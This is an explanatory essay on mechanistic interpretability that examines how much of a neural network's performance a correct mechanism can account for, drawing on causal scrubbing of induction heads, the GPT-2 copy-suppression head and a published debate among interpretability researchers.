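# Correct but incomplete mechanisms: when an explanation of a neural network is right but accounts for little of its performance

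## What it means for a correct mechanism to explain little

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Engineers design the training process but not the algorithm that the network ends up running, so researchers have to reverse-engineer it. They look for mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts inside the network, together with an account of what each part computes and how the parts combine to produce some behaviour. Sometimes experiments indicate that a mechanism really operates, but researchers find that it accounts for only a quarter or a tenth of the network's performance.

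Coverage is how much of a model's behaviour or performance an explanation accounts for, on whatever metric is used. Researchers disagree about what low coverage implies. It might suggest that the mechanism is wrong, or that it is right but most of the network is still unexplained, or it might mean very little.

### Prediction, loss and the parts of a language model

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69 nats and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*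 (2026) reports a loss of 3.96 nats per prediction for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 2.73 for Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024. Those averages correspond to probabilities of about 2% and 6.5% on the correct token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position, the network holds a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At any depth, that total equals the token's initial representation plus everything the heads and MLPs have contributed so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

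A well-studied mechanism shows how such parts combine. Suppose the text runs A B C A B, and the model must predict what follows the second B. A "previous-token head" in an early layer writes, at each position, information about the token just before it, so the position of C now contains information about B. An "induction head" in a later layer, working at the second B, matches that B to this information, attends to C and raises the probability of C. In a two-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues add that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, but the core principle is the same.

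### Ablation and circuits

The basic test of whether a part of a network matters is ablation. Researchers replace the part's activations with zeros, with an average, or with its values on a different input, then run the rest of the network as usual and see how the output changes.

Ablation also gives a way to test a whole proposed mechanism at once. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some task. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". To test a circuit for this task, researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how closely the remainder reproduces the intact model's behaviour. That closeness is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as a ratio:

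faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the difference between the scores the network gives to two competing answers, and "nothing" is the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's margin between the answers, and 0 means it recovers none of that margin. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in its target behaviour, so some shortfall is normal even for narrow tasks.

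### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave over

Heads and MLPs are awkward units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small additional network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept the model uses, such as "this text is in French".

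The rewriting is imperfect. For an activation x,

x = SAE(x) + error

and the error is simply whatever the reconstruction missed. The usual measure of its size is the fraction of variance unexplained:

fraction of variance unexplained = average of ‖x − SAE(x)‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 1. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call this unexplained variance "dark matter", and they found that it has a good deal of structure of its own.

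Researchers have to account for reconstruction error when they build circuits out of latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces computation through a replacement model, a copy of the original network in which more interpretable components stand in for the MLPs. These components are approximations, so the copy can diverge from the original. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes the common remedy in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. A "local" replacement model adds the reconstruction error back in, which preserves the original MLP outputs. The restored error appears as an error node in the circuit diagram.

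The sum is exact when it includes error nodes, but this doesn't show how much the explanation covers, because the researchers made it exact by adding back the part they could not explain. An Alignment Forum post, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, argues that such black-box nodes undermine the whole point of looking for interpretable circuits. At the least, anyone reading such a diagram needs to know how much of the result passes through the error nodes.

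### Loss recovered

The fraction of variance unexplained describes activations, and a model's activations are only a means to its predictions. A reconstruction could miss a large component that has little effect on the output, or a tiny one with a large effect. For this reason researchers also report loss recovered, which scores an explanation by its effect on the model's predictions:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the explanation) / (ablated loss − intact loss)

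Measuring how much of a model's performance an explanation accounts for takes three runs over the same text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows a typical protocol, using 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens each. The first run measures the intact model's loss. The second measures the loss with one layer's activation set to zero, and the third with that activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. An SAE that always returned zeros would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%. The same formula works for any explanation precise enough to replace the part it explains, though the percentage depends heavily on which ablation is used as the baseline.

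A correct mechanism can get a low score, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model has a total loss of 2,000 nats over a text of 1,000 tokens, and a baseline with the relevant parts ablated has a total loss of 4,000 nats. Researchers find a repetition rule, much like the induction mechanism above, that applies to 100 of the tokens and gives exactly the same predictions as the model on them. On the other 900 tokens, the explanation does no better than the baseline.

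| Invented example, total loss in nats | Ablated baseline | Repetition rule | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens where the rule applies | 520 | 20 | 20 |
| 900 other tokens | 3,480 | 3,480 | 1,980 |
| All 1,000 tokens | 4,000 | 3,500 | 2,000 |

The rule saves 500 of a possible 2,000 nats, so it recovers 25% of the loss. The entire shortfall comes from tokens where the rule doesn't apply. If the researchers had scored it only on the 100 tokens where it does apply, it would have recovered 100%.

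### Three ways for a correct mechanism to score low

The repetition rule scores low because it applies to few inputs. Barez and colleagues measure this separately as behavioural coverage, the share of inputs on which intervening on the mechanism changes the result by more than some threshold. If ablating the rule's parts disturbs only the repeated tokens, its behavioural coverage is 10%, while its loss recovered is 25%. Loss recovered is higher because the rule reduces the loss by an unusually large amount (5 nats a token) where it applies. Averages can also make an explanation look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a good aggregate faithfulness score can mask failures on individual inputs.

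A mechanism may also act on every input but be only one of several that contribute to the output. This is probably common, because transformer components add their outputs to a shared total. If the mechanism in the invented example instead saved half a nat on each of the 1,000 tokens, the saving would again be 500 nats and the score 25%, but the score would not rise to 100% on any subset of the text. Barez and colleagues give the example of an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris. An experiment can show that this pathway has a causal effect without identifying the other pathways that contribute to the same answer, which makes it hard to tell whether the MLP is sufficient alone or works jointly with other mechanisms. Researchers can reasonably distinguish a partial contribution on every input from a case like the repetition rule by narrowing the set of inputs, provided they can say in advance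 which inputs the mechanism is supposed to cover.

An explanation can also correctly identify what a model does but be too coarse about how strongly it does it. In the earlier example of 100 repeated tokens, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 82%. An explanation that picks out the same token on the same occasions, but assigns it only 10%, saves 290 nats instead of 500 and recovers 14.5%. SAEs have a known fault of this type, called shrinkage. Standard training penalises large latent values, so a latent's value can be too low even when its concept is plainly present in the text. Later designs reduce shrinkage by using separate calculations for whether a latent is active and how active it is.

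The coarse explanation is correct only on a charitable reading. The claim "this latent detects French text" is still true despite shrinkage, but the claim "this latent supplies the value that the rest of the network uses" is not. A low score caused by shrinkage therefore reveals an error in the explanation, whereas the repetition rule's low score does not.

### Three claims that low coverage might count against

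Interpretability researchers make claims of very different strength. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the network's internal representation up to an explanation of the network's computation. They point out that a network may not use a feature even if researchers can describe it well in words. Three broader claims are enough for the question of coverage.

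The weakest claim is that the mechanism operates, and the evidence for it comes from interventions. For the repetition rule, researchers would ablate the heads involved and check that predictions get much worse on repeated tokens but hold up elsewhere. They would compare the damage with that from ablating the same number of randomly chosen components. They might also swap in activations from a different text and see whether the predicted token changes as the rule implies. None of these tests uses the 25% figure. Low coverage could still matter indirectly, if the unexplained remainder leaves room for a rival account that fits the same experiments.

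A stronger claim is "this is what the component does", which implies that the component does nothing else important. Suppose that in the invented example a single attention head implements the repetition rule, and that ablating this head raises the model's loss by 800 nats, of which 500 fall on the repeated tokens. The other 300 nats are direct evidence that the head also does something else. The rule would still correctly describe something the head does, but it would be false as a description of the head's whole function. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about refusal, in which a chatbot declines a request. Researchers have found a direction in activation space that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but successful steering does not imply that the direction captures everything about how the model represents refusal.

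"We understand the model" is the strongest of the three claims, and its meaning is the least settled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish other practical goals. When coverage is low, an explanation may meet only the second part of this definition. A set of mechanisms that recovers 25% of the loss cannot support accurate prediction on arbitrary inputs, but it might be adequate for a practical goal, such as removing one unwanted behaviour, if it includes the mechanisms behind that behaviour.

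Much of the disagreement over low coverage is about which of these claims it threatens. The most demanding view is that low coverage counts against the mechanism itself, because an explanation that leaves out most of the performance may be wrong even about the part it seems to explain. The opposing view is that researchers can establish a mechanism beyond reasonable doubt despite low coverage, because they can confirm it experimentally without understanding the rest of the network. A third view is that the required coverage depends on the claim, with little needed to claim that a mechanism operates and a great deal needed to claim that the model is safe or understood.

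## The view that low coverage counts against a mechanism

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research defended the most demanding view of coverage in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda had argued that language models clearly contain structure that people can understand, citing induction heads and a neuron that responds to French text. Shlegeris disputed both examples. He claimed that induction heads do not exist, if the term means heads whose behaviour is "well explained" by saying that they perform induction.

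### What researchers had shown about induction heads

Strict induction finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and predicts the token that came after it. It requires an exact match on that one token and ignores everything else in the text.

An attention head can carry out this rule by computing a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query, and copies their values forward. In the earlier example, A B C A B, the standard account is that the query at the second B contains only the identity of B, the key at C contains only what the previous-token head wrote there, and the value at C contains only the identity of C.

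Anthropic researchers described these heads in 2021. They multiplied out the weight matrices of a small model and found a term that implements the rule. As Nanda pointed out, this showed that some heads sometimes do strict induction, but not that they do only that. In 2022 Anthropic studied models of up to 13 billion parameters and found heads that behaved the same way on repeated sequences of random tokens. Removing such heads made models worse at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions. Nanda expected the heads to perform many variants of induction too, such as matching a longer run of tokens or handling a word split into tokens differently the second time. The evidence did not show how much of the heads' contribution the strict rule accounts for.

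### How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to measure this. Researchers first write their explanation as a diagram of which parts of the network matter and what property of the input each part represents. If a part represents only one property, inputs that share that property should be interchangeable for that part. The researchers replace the part's activation with its activation on another input that has the same property. For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, they use activations from a randomly chosen input. They make all these swaps together, working back from the output to the input, and measure the loss. If the explanation is accurate, the loss should hardly change.

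Suppose a network takes a list of three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C is irrelevant. In the lists (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both first numbers are greater than 3, so researchers may replace A's activation on the first list with its activation on the second. They may not do the same for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C's activation can come from any list. If swapping A's activations makes the network less accurate, A must be passing on more than whether the first number is greater than 3.

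Redwood Research preferred swapping activations over setting them to zero or an average, because a swapped activation is one the part produces on some input. A swap breaks the activation's connection to the current input but keeps its usual range of values. Setting an activation to zero can put the network into a state it never otherwise enters, and any damage might come from that state.

The method can also score explanations too highly. It can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. Some networks also contain components that suppress a mechanism when it doesn't apply, and the method can overrate an explanation that omits them.

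### The induction explanation under test

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They scored each explanation only on predictions made just after certain tokens, chosen because induction tends to help there more than simple statistics about which token follows which. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers ran the two induction heads on a different, randomly chosen text and left the other heads alone. Each explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 gap that it recovers.

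The researchers tested the standard account one path at a time and then all together. They then revised it repeatedly.

| Explanation of what the induction heads use | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets query and key depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
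| Leaves four first-layer heads entirely intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads, restricts the fourth again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The researchers concluded that the standard account was "quite incorrect" for these heads. In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 0.36. Errors in different parts of this explanation therefore compound, so an explanation made of several mostly accurate claims can still get a low score.

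The revisions also show what the standard account had left out. Other heads in the first layer attend partly to the current or the previous token, and the induction heads use what those heads add. Allowing for this raised the score from 35% to 62%. The next revision changed the rule to let the induction heads use the last three tokens, which raised the score to 76%. For example, the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If "Mr. Dursley" appears early in a text and the model has now reached "Mrs. Durs", two tokens in a row match the earlier passage, which is better evidence for "ley" than one match would be.

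A further problem involved three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Attending to a copy produces the same output as attending to the token itself. But in a different text the copies are in different places, so swapping in attention patterns from that text disrupts the heads. When the researchers treated these heads as if they attended only to the current token, the score rose from 76% to 86%.

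The low initial score therefore did expose a mistake, since the heads take account of more than one matching token. But correcting it added only 14 of the 51 percentage points gained between 35% and 86%, counting the revisions in the order the researchers made them. The other 37 came from describing more accurately how information about the same tokens reaches the heads, which left the basic idea of matching and copying in place. Redwood's researchers also asked some of the researchers behind the 2022 induction-heads work, which had proposed the mechanism, to guess the score, and their guesses were roughly right.

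### Why Shlegeris denied that induction heads exist

Shlegeris thought induction might explain less than 1% of what is going on in these heads, on his preferred way of thinking about it. Nanda found this implausibly low and proposed replacing the heads with a short program that does strict induction, then measuring how much of the loss it recovered compared with replacing the heads' output with its average. Shlegeris guessed it would recover 10–20%, and Greenblatt thought this about right given the causal scrubbing results.

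The 10–20% figure is an estimate made in conversation, and it doesn't follow directly from the measured 35%. The scrubbing experiment keeps the trained heads and restricts the information that reaches them, whereas a program would replace the heads altogether. The program would lack any sensitivity the heads have to how likely a repetition is, so it would predict a repeat just as strongly after "of" as after "Durs". The 35% was also measured on tokens selected to favour induction, and the researchers report lower scores when all tokens are included. An estimate below 35% is reasonable, but only the experiment Nanda described would show whether 10–20% is right.

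If the estimate is right, at least 80% of the heads' contribution comes from something other than strict induction. Some of it may come from looser forms of induction and some from unrelated functions. Shlegeris argues that "induction head" is then a poor description of the component, even if the head sometimes follows the rule exactly. This is a strong objection to the claim that induction is what the head does, but a much weaker one to the claim that an induction mechanism operates inside it, which Nanda was mainly defending. He didn't believe that models contain heads that do nothing but induction. He thought induction heads showed that models aren't entirely incomprehensible, and he accepted that they might be evidence against models being very clean.

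Shlegeris later put the general view more bluntly in a January 2024 review of *Causal Scrubbing*, writing that the method makes explanations look bad because they really are unimpressive. He added that *Causal Scrubbing* had failed to persuade many people that a poor score means an explanation is importantly unfaithful, and he doubted that researchers would ever produce very faithful explanations of anything but toy models. An earlier comment by a co-author of the method is more cautious. The co-author would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct at 95%, but regarded explanations scoring around 20% or 50% as "partially correct" and admitted to not really knowing what those numbers meant. The cautious view seems more defensible for the induction result, given how much of the standard account survived the revisions.

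### The French neuron

Nanda and his collaborators found a neuron that activates on French text. Shlegeris replied that the neuron might be doing something inexplicable that happens only when the text is French. In support, Greenblatt argued that a model may have many neurons that look roughly like French detectors, and they can't all be doing the same thing. Each is probably doing something more specific, so much of a neuron's usefulness may lie in the difference between its actual value and the value you would predict from its label.

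An invented example shows how this could happen even when the label looks very good. Suppose that 10% of a model's text is French. A neuron has the value 3 on French text when the next word should be "le", 7 when it should be "la", and 0 on all other text. The two French cases are equally common. A researcher who labels the neuron "French" would predict 5 on French text and 0 elsewhere. The neuron's variance is 2.65 and the variance of the researcher's errors is 0.4, so the label explains about 85% of the variance. But if other neurons already encode that the text is French, this neuron's only useful contribution is to distinguish "le" from "la", and the label would account for none of that contribution.

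Greenblatt cited supporting evidence from Anthropic's work on dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders. That work describes feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. This makes it plausible that a broad label such as "French" covers several distinct functions, but it doesn't establish that this neuron works that way.

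Nanda agreed with the argument. He said that there are several French neurons, some much more important than others, and that his team had studied this one only on a collection of European Parliament text and hadn't tried hard to show that it responds only to French. He had meant it as an example of more structure than a random network would have. Greenblatt accepted that much but thought the field needed a far higher standard. The argument is compatible with the observation that the neuron responds to French, but it weakens the inference from what a neuron responds to, which researchers can find by reading examples, to what the rest of the network uses it for.

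### Why recovering 98% might not be enough

Shlegeris observed in the dialogue that an explanation of a whole model can recover a very high share of the loss without covering any of the abilities that make the model impressive. Most of the reduction in loss comes from easy things, such as basic syntax, that even small, old models have learned. He said that GPT-2 Small is already most of the way in loss from an ablated model to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

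Greenblatt turned this into a threshold. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works. A crude baseline, which predicts tokens from simple frequencies, has a loss of 7.0 nats. A weaker model has a loss of 2.1 and a stronger one 2.0. The weaker model's own score, measured as if it were an explanation of the stronger model, is

(7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 4.9 / 5.0 = 98%

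An explanation that recovers 98% of the stronger model's loss therefore predicts text only as well as the weaker model does, and may contain nothing specific to the stronger model.

| Loss recovered from the stronger model | Resulting loss | Share of its advantage over the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.50 nats | Below zero |
| 98% | 2.10 nats | 0% |
| 99% | 2.05 nats | 50% |
| 99.6% | 2.02 nats | 80% |

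Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of the loss would perform no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He called this a ballpark figure that he needed to check, and thought the standard for large models should be about 99%. He worried that a future model's dangerous abilities would be among those that weaker models lack, so an explanation that recovered 90% might cover only the parts that nobody was worried about. Nanda suggested instead measuring how much of the difference in loss between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation recovers. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the same quantity, and that someone would still have to decide how high the number should be.

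Nanda called the point about GPT-3.5 compelling. It is a strong argument about understanding a whole model, because a score of 98% is compatible with missing everything new. But it gives no reason to doubt a particular mechanism. An account of induction could be accurate even if the weaker model performs induction equally well.

### Two replies and the answers to them

Nanda first replied that a stronger model's advantage is uneven. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. He cited research suggesting that larger models improve mainly by predicting more tokens almost perfectly, though he noted that it used much smaller models. In the invented example, an average difference of 0.1 nats adds up to 100 nats over 1,000 tokens, and it could all come from 20 tokens worth 5 nats each. An explanation that recovers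 98% of the loss could then miss everything that distinguishes the stronger model, even if another that recovers only 90% includes all of it.

If the difference is concentrated in this way, researchers should test their explanations in those places. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, made this point in a comment on the dialogue, and Greenblatt agreed. If GPT-3.5 does half as well as GPT-4 on some task, an explanation that supports 80% of GPT-4's performance must contain something GPT-3.5 lacks. Greenblatt gave the example of interview-level programming problems, estimating that GPT-4 solves 50% of them and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. An explanation that could solve 40% would impress him, but he expected this to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text, because solving such a problem takes so many abilities.

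Shlegeris proposed a direct experiment in which researchers would extract an explanation from a large model, add it to a small one, and try to bring the small model 80% of the way to the large model's performance on a task where the large one is vastly better. He and Greenblatt both expected it to fail, and Nanda wasn't very optimistic either. Under the first reply, then, an explanation doesn't need 98% coverage on all text, but it does need to pass a test that nobody in the dialogue expected researchers to pass soon.

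Nanda's second reply was that ablation itself damages the model. Models rescale their activations before each component uses them (LayerNorm), so replacing one component's output can change the scale for others. Some heads also partly cancel or reinforce one another, so altering one can disrupt their combined effect. The missing performance might therefore come from damage done by the test. Shlegeris asked why one shouldn't prefer the simpler conclusion that the explanation is importantly wrong.

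There is evidence that ablation has side effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that models partly compensate when researchers ablate individual heads, and that possibly 30% of this compensation comes from the change in LayerNorm's scaling. This side effect offsets some of the damage, so it doesn't straightforwardly excuse a low score. The induction experiment supports Nanda more. Treating the three same-token heads more carefully raised the score by 10 points, largely because the swaps had disrupted heads whose output was simple. Including more tokens raised it by 14 points, because the explanation had been wrong about what the heads use. A low score can evidently have either cause, and researchers have to revise the explanation to find out which.

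Greenblatt was open to a more general remedy, in which researchers insert the explanation and then retrain the rest of the model or fit a simple linear adjustment. This should recover performance lost only because of a mismatch of scale. He acknowledged that this had difficulties. An obvious one is that the retrained model might learn what the explanation left out, which would make the explanation look better than it is.

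### Wentworth's screening standard

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defended a high standard on different grounds in a comment that he called a rant and didn't necessarily endorse on reflection. He argued in the comments on the dialogue that science progresses by finding a small set of variables that almost completely determines some outcome. Once researchers know those variables, nothing else in the system tells them much more about the outcome. The variables then "screen off" the rest:

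P(outcome | the few variables, everything else) ≈ P(outcome | the few variables)

Wentworth thought that Greenblatt's 99% was a reasonable everyday standard and that some cases would need many more nines. The precision matters because such a finding is valuable for what it rules out. If a few variables determine 99% of an outcome, researchers can mostly ignore the thousands of others, but if they determine 35%, almost any of the others might still be important.

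Wentworth's standard is still easier to satisfy in one respect, because it doesn't require a complete mechanistic explanation. Finding variables that screen off one small part of a model would be progress even if researchers understood nothing else about it. On his view, a mechanism can therefore cover little of the whole model, but covering little of the part it is supposed to explain is a serious objection to it. Both the standard account of induction and the revised account, at 89%, fall far short of 99% on this test.

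Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that interpretability researchers were already looking for small sets of variables but couldn't reach 99%, even on narrow behaviours, without including a large fraction of the model. Wentworth recommended repeatedly investigating whatever an explanation left unexplained. Shah answered that people had tried this, and he guessed that the messiness at the 99% level is in the models themselves. Wentworth thought the problem was that the methods were primitive. Shah remained optimistic about interpretability because he wasn't convinced that useful applications require 99%.

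Nanda had told Greenblatt and Shlegeris that he would be much less optimistic about the field if it needed to explain 99%, because he expected models to be large collections of heuristics that interact in complicated ways. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, he had moved away from hoping that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models and saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. Someone can concede that researchers should expect to explain less than they had hoped and still believe that the mechanisms they have found are real.

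## The view that a mechanism can be right at low coverage

In his dialogue with Greenblatt and Shlegeris, Nanda argued that interpretability can be useful without fully explaining how a model does something, because understanding an important part, or just the gist, may be enough. He separately argued that language models have real structure, a claim he had defended with the example of induction heads. Some heads look very much like induction heads while others seem to have nothing to do with induction, and this pattern recurs across models.

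The same induction motif appears in different networks, which would be surprising if attention heads had no understandable structure. This recurrence is evidence for an induction mechanism, even if induction is only a small part of what those heads do. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism's details, since several variants of induction could produce the same motif.

The first claim depends on practical results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda later described his team's shift to proxy tasks that researchers can test on today's models. The shift changes what he wants to use mechanisms for, but it doesn't affect whether the mechanisms his field has found are real.

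### A head that suppresses copying

Nanda's best example of a well-explained component was L10H7, one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied this head under his supervision in *Copy Suppression* (2023) and claimed that it has one main role across all the model's training text.

Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network predict "love" as the next word, copying it from the text. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, so the model predicts "war". With L10H7 ablated, the model predicts "love" instead. The head therefore corrects a crude tendency to repeat words, which reduces the model's loss on average.

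The researchers first looked for this behaviour in ordinary web text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if a token from earlier in the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose scores it lowered most. About 80% of the sample met all three conditions.

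They then looked for the same mechanism in the head's weights, without using any text. For each token in the vocabulary, they multiplied out the relevant matrices to find which next tokens the head would suppress if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten most suppressed. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting only one given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token.

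The second result might only show that the head matches similar vectors, since GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn its final state into predictions. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with the representation of a token in the text in place of a prediction. The match was weaker, which suggests that the head responds specifically to the model's predictions.

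### Where the 77% comes from

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's effect this account explains by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, an attention head adds up one vector from each earlier token it attends to. The researchers kept the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point and replaced the rest with averages. They then reduced each remaining vector to the part that lowers the score of the token it came from. In the "love and war" example, this preserves the suppression of "love" and removes almost everything else.

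They compared the result with an ablation that replaces the head's whole direct contribution to the output with its average:

effect explained = 1 − (average divergence with only copy suppression / average divergence with the head ablated)

Divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered model's probabilities are from the intact model's and is zero when the two are identical. The score was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions that ablating the head changed most.

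In the dialogue, Nanda described the 77% as a share of loss recovered and said it falls to 30–40% for a more specific explanation. The paper's figures differ somewhat.

| What the researchers restricted | Measure | Share of the head's effect preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Divergence | 81.1% |
| Choice of earlier tokens only | Divergence | 95.2% |
| Both | Divergence | 76.9% |
| Both | Net change in loss | 82% |
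| Both | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention, recomputed from the predicted token alone | Divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | Divergence | 61% |

The 76.9% is for the model's predictions. The corresponding figure for loss is 82%, but it allows errors to cancel. If the simplified head makes one prediction too good and another too bad by the same amount, the net error is zero. When the researchers counted the size of each error regardless of direction, the score fell to 45%. Cancellation matters a lot here because the head makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better.

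The 25% and 61% come from a separate experiment, and Nanda's 30–40% lies between them. In the 76.9% test, the researchers kept the head's own attention weights for the tokens they retained, so the test shows which tokens matter and what the head does with them, but it doesn't test any explanation of what determines how strongly the head attends. The separate experiment tested one such explanation, that the head sets its attention strength by reading a single direction in the residual stream, the one that represents the predicted token. When the researchers recomputed attention using only that direction and left the head's output unrestricted, they recovered 25%.

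Including directions for related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. The numbers were fitted on different text from that used for scoring. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the improved version contains about 100,000 fitted numbers. These numbers improve the prediction but don't show what the head is reading.

Shlegeris replied that 30–40% is not a complete explanation and that the standard might need to be "many nines of reliability". He also asked why anyone would take a score of around 50% as a good sign. His first objection is clearly right about this account, because McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when or how much the head suppresses copying.

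The paper's results for other heads are a less obvious reason for caution about the higher figure, 76.9%. Under the same restrictions, many other heads in the last three layers kept more than half of their effect. L10H7 scored highest, but a head can evidently score well over 50% on this test without copy suppression being its main function. The 76.9% is persuasive mainly because it agrees with the evidence from the weights.

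### The search for counterexamples

The missing 23% of the head's effect might come from a different function. Nanda said that, as far as he knew, his collaborators had found no example where the head mattered for another reason. They used a program to filter out clear copy suppression from the top 5% of cases, then read a random sample of the rest. Most were variants of copy suppression that the program had missed, such as a word that GPT-2 splits into tokens differently when there is no space before it.

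The researchers revised their view of the mechanism after examining cases where the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first. In 90% of these, the most suppressed token was a close relative of the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". They concluded that the head is better described as suppressing a word and its relatives than as suppressing only identical tokens.

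The researchers also examined cases where the specific account failed. Even the improved version differed substantially from the real model in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of those 57, the head attended most to a capitalised word, far more often than expected by chance. They thought their method was failing to recognise ordinary copy suppression of names. But in the same appendix they say that the experiment "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions", which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

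The search was also narrower than Nanda's summary might suggest, because it covered only the predictions that the head improved most. The other half of the head's benefit comes from the remaining 95% of predictions, where a second function with small effects could easily go unnoticed. The evidence supports the claim that copy suppression is what the head does where it helps most, but it doesn't rule out a second function.

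### Complete for which question?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers of science have argued about incomplete mechanisms since around 2000, mainly using case studies from twentieth-century biology. Carl Craver distinguishes a mechanism sketch, which has gaps that its author may cover with a word such as "encodes" or "processes", from an ideally complete description, which includes everything relevant to the phenomenon. Most scientific models lie between the two.

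Craver warns that people forget which words in a sketch are placeholders, and then feel that they understand a process when they have only named it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he denies being committed to the view that every added detail improves an explanation, and he accepts that ideally complete explanations would often be unwieldy.

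Craver and David Kaplan developed this position in 2020. They argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast, a question of the form "why this rather than that?" An explanation is complete for a given contrast when it includes all the factors that make a difference to it, and nothing else. An account with half of these factors may be true, but it explains less than an account with all of them.

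McDougall and colleagues can explain well why L10H7 lowered the score of "love" rather than "fair". The model was already predicting "love", and the word appeared earlier in the text. They can't explain why the head lowered the score by this much rather than half as much, and "detects the prediction" is a placeholder in Craver's sense until someone finds what the head reads. They offer three theories of why training produced such a head, including that it makes the model less overconfident, but they don't choose between them.

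The same study therefore provides an almost complete answer to one question and only an outline of an answer to another. Its 25% score applies to the second answer. The score is strong evidence against the specific account of attention, but gives little reason to doubt the first answer.

A danger of this view is that someone who chooses the contrast after seeing the results can always find one that their explanation covers. A researcher who set out to explain how strongly the head attends, but ended up explaining only which word it suppresses, would need to say that the original explanation had failed.

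### What neuroscientists knew about the visual cortex

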